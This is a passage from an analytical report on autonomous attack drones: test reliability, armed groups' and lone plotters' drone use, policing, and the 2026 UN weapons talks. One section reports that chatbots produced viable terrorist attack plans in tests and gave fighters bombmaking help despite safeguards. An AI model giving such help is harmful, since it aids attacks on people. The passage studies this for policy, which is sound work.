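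The last row may be the least familiar. To be 95 percent confident that its drone would attack a protected person or vehicle less than once in 1,000 encounters, an army would need 2,995 realistic encounters in a row without a mistake. Soldiers flew 1,858 sorties in the second Gauntlet across 23 models, or about 81 for each. Eighty-one successes in a row would show about 96 percent reliability with the same confidence, which is good for a cheap munition but can't support a promise about rare mistakes. Testers can add trials by running recorded footage through the software, but this tests only recognition, and only on scenes already filmed. Vendors also revise their software every week or month, so the evidence for one version becomes less and less useful for judging the next. Researchers have no agreed way to work out how far confidence in one version of a trained model should apply to another,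 or how far results from test conditions apply to conditions an enemy has invented since.

### The claim that no breakthrough is needed

Choussat's view that only integration remains fits the first half of the table well. Volunteers, a state with a modest budget per aircraft and several Ukrainian start-ups all turned terminal guidance into a supplied product without any scientific advance. Where Western projects fell behind, the causes in the record were catapults, motors, batteries, parts and procurement, not the limits of computer vision. Limited Russian use of target-selecting drones suggests that striking conspicuous objects in a chosen area also requires no scientific advance, as long as the user tolerates misses and wrong targets.

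The Gillis were right that integration takes a long time and that money does not remove this stage. It took Helsing and Stark more than a year after they had flying aircraft, and Replicator spent two years on it without producing the thousands of systems it promised. But the "only" in the claim is wrong, because the Molniya's makers got through integration without an advanced arms industry behind the original design, though they needed a state to finish the work.

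The claim fails for an army that intends to obey the law of war wherever it fights. Such an army could use target-selecting drones at sea, against other drones, or in places that civilians have left. To use them where civilians and fighters are mixed, it would need software with the abilities described in the last three rows, which cheaper hardware won't provide. Progress may come from better sensors and larger onboard models as well as new ideas, so it need not depend on a single breakthrough.

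An army can field a weapon before its technical problems are solved. Russia sent drones that select their own targets to Zaporizhzhia before solving the problem of telling friend, foe and bystander apart, and three people died beside a petrol station. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to NPR.

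## The record of armed groups and lone attackers

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of an armed group or lone attacker using a drone with onboard AI to find or follow its target, though many have attacked with drones or planned to. These users face no weapons reviews and can use drones that an army would reject. If cheap boards and free software had removed the main barriers to an autonomous weapon, some of them would probably have tried one by now.

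### Armed groups since 2004

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was the first insurgent organisation known to have a drone programme. According to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief from Australia's Lowy Institute, the group flew surveillance missions over Israel as early as 2004 and later used drones to carry explosives, with a lot of help from Iran. The Australian Federal Police funded the project behind the brief.

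The Islamic State was the first terrorist group to use drones on a large scale, using consumer quadcopters. It used them to scout a Syrian air base before capturing the base in 2014, and later to direct artillery and drop small munitions. By June 2017 its drones were attacking American troops and disrupting airstrikes around Raqqa, according to a Washington Post report that Paterson and Khalil cite.

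The Houthis in Yemen, who also have Iranian help, built a drone programme with much longer range. *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) counts 115 Houthi drone attacks between April 2018 and October 2019, about six a month. A Houthi strike on a Yemeni training camp in 2020 killed 79 people, but it used missiles as well as drones. According to The Conversation's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*, a drone attack by Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia, killed American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan in January 2024, the first American deaths attributed to enemy drones.

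Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Some knocked out surveillance equipment, which delayed the Israeli response. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, had its own drone factories. It also governed territory, so its drone production is better evidence of what a small state can do than of what a hidden cell can do.

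The newest large campaign is in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out its first armed drone strike in September 2023. ADF's *drone terror rising* (2026), an article in a magazine that US Africa Command publishes, cites a Moroccan think tank's count of more than 30 drone attacks in the region from then until June 2025, 82 percent of them in the last four months of that period. The rate rose from roughly one attack every three months to about six a month. *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025), a study from the same think tank, gives a lower figure of over a dozen "coordinated operations" in the same period. One operation may include several attacks, or the larger count may include other groups.

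JNIM's attack on a Malian base at Boulikessi killed more than 100 soldiers, and one at Dioura killed 41. Fighters on the ground probably caused many of those deaths, so the totals don't measure what the drones did. In October 2025, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks in Nigeria. The army drove off the attackers, killing 50 and losing five soldiers. An expert told DW that the group's use of armed drones was "very symbolic" and that he didn't think it was a game-changer.

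Few accounts identify who steered each drone. The table's entries on this are inferred mostly from the type of aircraft, since a consumer quadcopter normally has a pilot.

| Group and period | Who flew the drones | Onboard AI confirmed | Help from a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria, 2014–2017 | Pilots | No | None known |
| Houthis, 2018–2019 | Pilots; long-range drones probably followed preset routes | No | Iran |
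| Hamas, October 2023 | Pilots | No | Iran |
| JNIM, 2023–2025 | Pilots | No | None known |
| ISWAP, 2025 | Pilots | No | None known |
| Hezbollah, 2026 | Pilots, many through a fibre-optic cable | No | Iran |

Kozlowskyj writes that insurgents get most of their drones directly from sponsors, along with training. That seems true of the groups Iran supports, but not of those in the Sahel. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point told ADF that African groups' drone work was "mostly homegrown". JNIM may have learned from a Malian separatist group when one of that group's colonels defected to JNIM in 2024, though Milnes and Lyammouri couldn't confirm that the two groups coordinated.

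The Islamic State and JNIM are the best evidence of what a group without a state sponsor can do with commercial hardware. By spring 2025 JNIM was attacking about as often as the Houthis had in 2018 and 2019, although the Houthis' drones could fly much further. Cheap drones seem to have let unsponsored groups attack often at short range, while the long-range programmes belong mostly to groups backed by a government.

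Mexican cartels also attack rivals and security forces with piloted drones, but the Lowy brief mentions the cartels only as an example that extremists with military backgrounds discuss online.

### Plots by individuals and small cells

Paterson and Khalil describe nine cases outside war zones between 2011 and 2025 in which people attacked or planned to attack with drones. Police stopped six before any drone flew, three in the United States and one each in Britain, Belgium and Australia. In the Australian case, in November 2025, police arrested seven people and found an explosive device mounted on a drone.

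Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, survived a drone attack in 2018, and Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, survived one in 2021. Paterson and Khalil link the first attack to defectors from Venezuela's armed forces and blame Iraqi insurgents for the second. The ninth case is a 2020 incident at a power station in Pennsylvania, for which the brief gives no outcome.

Paterson and Khalil write that drone plots have increased sharply over the past five years. Six of their nine cases date from 2021 or later, compared with three in the ten years before. If plots had been equally likely throughout, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. The increase is probably real, but the brief's cases are examples rather than a systematic count, and researchers find recent cases more easily than old ones. Drones also became a common consumer product over the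 same years, so their share of all plots may have risen much less than ordinary drone ownership did.

Some attackers used drones only to scout. The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had flown one over his targets beforehand, and the attacker in one of the 2024 attempts to kill Donald Trump also scouted with a drone.

The brief reports no onboard AI in any of these cases. It concludes that domestic extremists' attempts "have so far fallen short", but warns against treating that record as a limit on what they might do.

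### Claims that armed groups already use onboard AI

Some writers claim that armed groups have autonomous drones. Gamba (2025) writes in *Above the Battlefield* that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State "now deploy such systems in combat", meaning drones with AI assistance, but gives no date, place or recovered part. ADF reports that terrorist groups have used drones that find and attack targets without an operator in "some recent attacks", but doesn't name the groups or the attacks. The same article quotes Milnes and Lyammouri, who study these groups closely, as saying that greater onboard autonomy "could emerge over time", which suggests that they know of no confirmed case in the Sahel.

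The Turkish-made Kargu, used in Libya in 2020, is not a confirmed case either. Russell described its users as non-state forces, but the UN Panel of Experts on Libya attributed the drone to forces of the internationally recognised government. Nobody has shown publicly that its autonomous mode was on. The Kargu was also a finished product from a manufacturer, so even a confirmed attack would be evidence about the arms trade more than about cheap computers.

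The lack of confirmed cases means more where investigators examine the drones they recover. Ukraine takes recovered Russian drones apart and publishes what it finds, but there is no comparable public record for Mali or Burkina Faso, so a drone with an AI board could have exploded there without any investigator noticing. Police in Western countries usually seize the drone and present it in court, so a missed case is less likely. Even so, finding no onboard AI in nine cases is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with AI being present in up to 28 percent of such plots. For 30 Sahel attacks with no AI found, the limit would be about 10 percent, but only if someone had examined every drone.

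The record therefore can't rule out a few hidden or unrecognised uses, but it is fairly good evidence against frequent use, because Israel, the United States and several European governments have strong reasons to look for such use and publicise what they find.

### Why confirmed cases are missing

Armed groups may have little need for autonomous drones because piloted ones already do what most groups want. According to ADF, the armies of the Sahel have no dedicated system for stopping terrorist drones, so JNIM would gain little from software designed to work through jamming. Israel jams drones, and Hezbollah responded by controlling them over fibre-optic cables. Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Hezbollah's growing use of these drones had exposed a serious gap in Israel's defences. In *Israel’s military and tech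 industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat*, Diamond (2026) describes footage of one drone after another hitting its target, including a tank. Groups publish their hits and not their misses, so the footage doesn't show a hit rate, but it does show that a well-equipped group could cause serious trouble for a technically advanced army with a person steering every drone.

For lone attackers, getting explosives and keeping the plot secret seem harder than guiding the drone. Police stopped six of the nine plots before launch, so better guidance would not have helped those plotters. This evidence is biased, because police announce the plots they stop and nobody counts the people who gave up quietly.

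A third possibility is that groups lack the data, testing and skills. Paterson and Khalil write that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, test facilities and specialist knowledge, whereas 3D printing needs far less. Yet they also list "AI-assisted navigation" among the easily available technologies that are lowering barriers. Both statements could be right if the second refers to features that come with a purchased drone. Coding is also less of an obstacle now that AI models write usable flight software. Data may be less scarce for these groups than for hobbyists, because the Islamic State, JNIM and Hezbollah all film their attacks. The best evidence for this explanation would be a group that tried to build an autonomous drone and failed, but there is no public example of one.

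The last explanation is that armed groups are simply behind and will catch up. The table gives some earlier delays.

| Group | Starting point | Later point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Surveillance flights, 2014 | Attacks on American troops at Raqqa, reported June 2017 | About 3 years |
| JNIM | First armed strike, September 2023 | About six attacks a month, from March 2025 | 18 months |
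| ISWAP | Members ask Syrian jihadists about drones, October 2014 | Armed drones in four simultaneous attacks, October 2025 | 11 years |
| Hezbollah | Fibre-optic drones spread in Ukraine, 2024 | Growing use in Lebanon, mid-2026 | About 2 years |

The Islamic State took about three years to move from its first known use of drones to large-scale use. The figure is approximate because the group may have flown drones before 2014, and the Raqqa report describes a campaign already under way. The date for ISWAP's inquiry comes from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Lawfare dates drone use by African armed groups to about 2020, mainly for surveillance and propaganda, so ISWAP was interested in drones years before it could use them. A group may still take a decade to use a technology that it knows about and wants.

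Ukrainian firms were selling terminal guidance in quantity by 2024, and investigators first reported Russian V2Us without an operator link in September 2025. If armed groups follow two to three years later, their first substantial use would come between 2026 and 2028. The lack of confirmed cases in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against groups catching up.

Some armed groups are interested in AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, including ISWAP, and conducted 57 interviews in all, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Interviewees described units dedicated to AI and foreign trainers who demonstrated chatbots on a projector. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that members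 asked AI for advice on newly captured weapons, raids and their drones' explosives. None of the published accounts describes AI on board a drone. Chatbots need only a phone and an internet connection, which may explain why they spread first. The study mostly covers 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show what the groups have tried since.

The first explanation seems the best supported for armed groups, and the one based on explosives and secrecy seems the best supported for individuals. If piloted drones are enough only because defences are weak, better jamming should increase demand for autonomy. Nigeria would be a good place to watch for that change, since it has bought handheld jammers and begun training on a drone-detection radar. According to ADF, fibre-optic drones were still untried in the Sahel and Somalia as of May 2026, and they might well arrive there before onboard AI.

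### Attackers who do not care whom they hit

Choussat argues that an indiscriminate attacker needs much less autonomy. A stronger version of the argument is that such an attacker needs neither reliability nor large numbers. The best example for the stronger version is the Zaporizhzhia drone, which missed its target and still killed three people. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, points out that the war had by then killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, nearly all of them by other means. Russia also had factories and a supply of military explosives, and could accept losing the drones that killed nobody.

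Armed groups have aimed most of their drone attacks at particular targets. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* cites an analyst at ACLED, which counts incidents of political violence, as saying that most of JNIM's drone attacks in Mali and Burkina Faso targeted soldiers and allied militias, although some hit civilians, including at markets. It mentions only one ISWAP drone attack known to have hit civilians. Of the 115 Houthi attacks, 62 were on infrastructure and 27 on military bases or troops. Because these groups want to hit chosen targets, they need the accuracy that a pilot provides.

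The claim fits some lone attackers better, such as the Arizona teenager police arrested in 2024 over a plan to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix. An attacker who does not care which people are hit does not need a drone that recognises targets, but still has to obtain explosives, keep the plan secret and get a working aircraft to a crowded place. Someone with only one drone arguably needs it to be more reliable than an army would, because an army can send another.

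An attacker with no particular target also gains least from software that recognises targets. The Gillis' comparison with car bombs applies here, as does the Christchurch case, in which the killer used a drone to scout his targets and guns to murder people. Autonomy could still let a group launch more drones than it has pilots, as Russell points out, but more drones would also require more explosives and give people more chances to notice the preparations. Hamas, which had thousands of members and controlled a territory, used pilots to fly just over 100 drones on 7 October.

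The strong version of the claim that cheap hardware lowers the barrier is right when the aim is disruption, which doesn't require autonomy. Drone incursions shut down major London airports in 2018 and 2019 without a weapon. The Conversation notes that most drone incidents near sensitive sites so far have had no malicious intent.

### Sales, registration and police powers

Sales checks would make parts harder to get, mainly for people buying in bulk, but there is little evidence that they work for small drones. ADF attributes terrorist groups' easy access to drones in Africa partly to porous borders and weak import controls, which suggests the barrier there is low but doesn't show that stricter rules would raise it. The Conversation proposes that commercial 3D-printing firms keep records of their jobs and mark critical parts. Paterson and Khalil want a shared list of prohibited designs for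 printed drone parts, similar to existing rules on printed guns, though they acknowledge that many of the same parts have legitimate uses. Neither proposal has been trialled. Export controls on computing boards don't apply to boards bought in a local shop.

Registration and remote identification, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and location, make it harder to fly a drone secretly. The United States requires the signal from most registered drones, and the European Union introduced a similar rule for many drones in 2024. The signal helps police dismiss harmless flights faster, but an attacker has no reason to obey the rule. In 2024, drones made some 350 intrusions over 100 American military installations, and authorities could not identify the operators despite weeks of investigation.

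Geofencing, which stops a drone from flying in restricted areas, depends on the manufacturer. DJI, the Chinese company with about 70 percent of the world consumer drone market, announced in November 2025 that it would replace its hard limits with warnings. The Conversation states that the United States does not require geofencing, and this seems to be right. Paterson and Khalil list American rules among those that do, but the American rule their brief cites concerns identification.

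Several governments have given police more power to stop drones. Britain did so in the Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, after a drone scare closed Gatwick Airport. In December 2025 the American Safer Skies Act let state and local police protect certain sites from drones, and Germany and Australia were considering similar powers. These laws make an attack less likely to succeed at a protected site, which matters most to attackers with few drones, but they don't make drones harder to build or buy. Each defensive system covers a small area, so most public places will have none.

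The volume of ordinary illegal flights makes an attack harder to spot. New York police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, or 276,000 a year, according to a September 2026 report by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American police think tank, as summarised in SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026). If one of those flights in a year were an attack and police wrongly suspected only 1 percent of the rest, they would have about 2,760 false alarms. Officers also seized hundreds of drones near World Cup matches in summer 2026, which shows that police can find careless pilots, but not how well they would do against someone who had planned to avoid them.

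### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies try to stop their chatbots from helping with attacks, which should keep the skill barrier higher, but recent tests suggest these safeguards are unreliable. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. In October Tech Against Terrorism found that three in five AI models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A plan judged viable is still a long way from an attack, and neither test measured whether someone could use the answers to build a working drone.

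Juelich's interviews are better evidence of real use. Former fighters said they had used models from six companies, including in making explosives, and one commander credited AI with making a bomb more powerful. These accounts come from memory, and nobody has published a test of whether the advice helped. Juelich told AFP that the companies' safeguards should have blocked the questions about explosives but didn't, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The safeguards may have improved since.

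The limits probably matter more for explosives than for drones. A company can refuse questions about bombs with little effect on its other customers, but film-makers and hobbyists also use software that follows a person or flies a preset route. If explosives are the harder part for lone attackers, refusals would also do the most good there. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but not to transform terrorism overnight, and nothing in the drone record so far contradicts this.

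### The UN talks in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. They were supposed to decide at its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to start negotiating binding rules.

Support looked broad beforehand. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, instead proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or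 were open to negotiating one.

The text then got weaker during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

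States agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and left the decision on its legal status until drafting is finished. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the group works by consensus, any single state can still block such rules in 2028, as Løvold points out. He thinks states that want a treaty will have to look elsewhere. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country without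 that country's consent.

None of this directly restrains armed groups, which are not parties to the convention. A treaty could still affect them by limiting which weapons states make and pass on, since several of the most capable groups rely on a state sponsor. It would do much less about a person with a consumer drone and a downloaded model, as Scharre roughly argued in 2017. Its effect would also depend on enforcement. The Kargu, for example, reached Libya despite a binding UN arms embargo.
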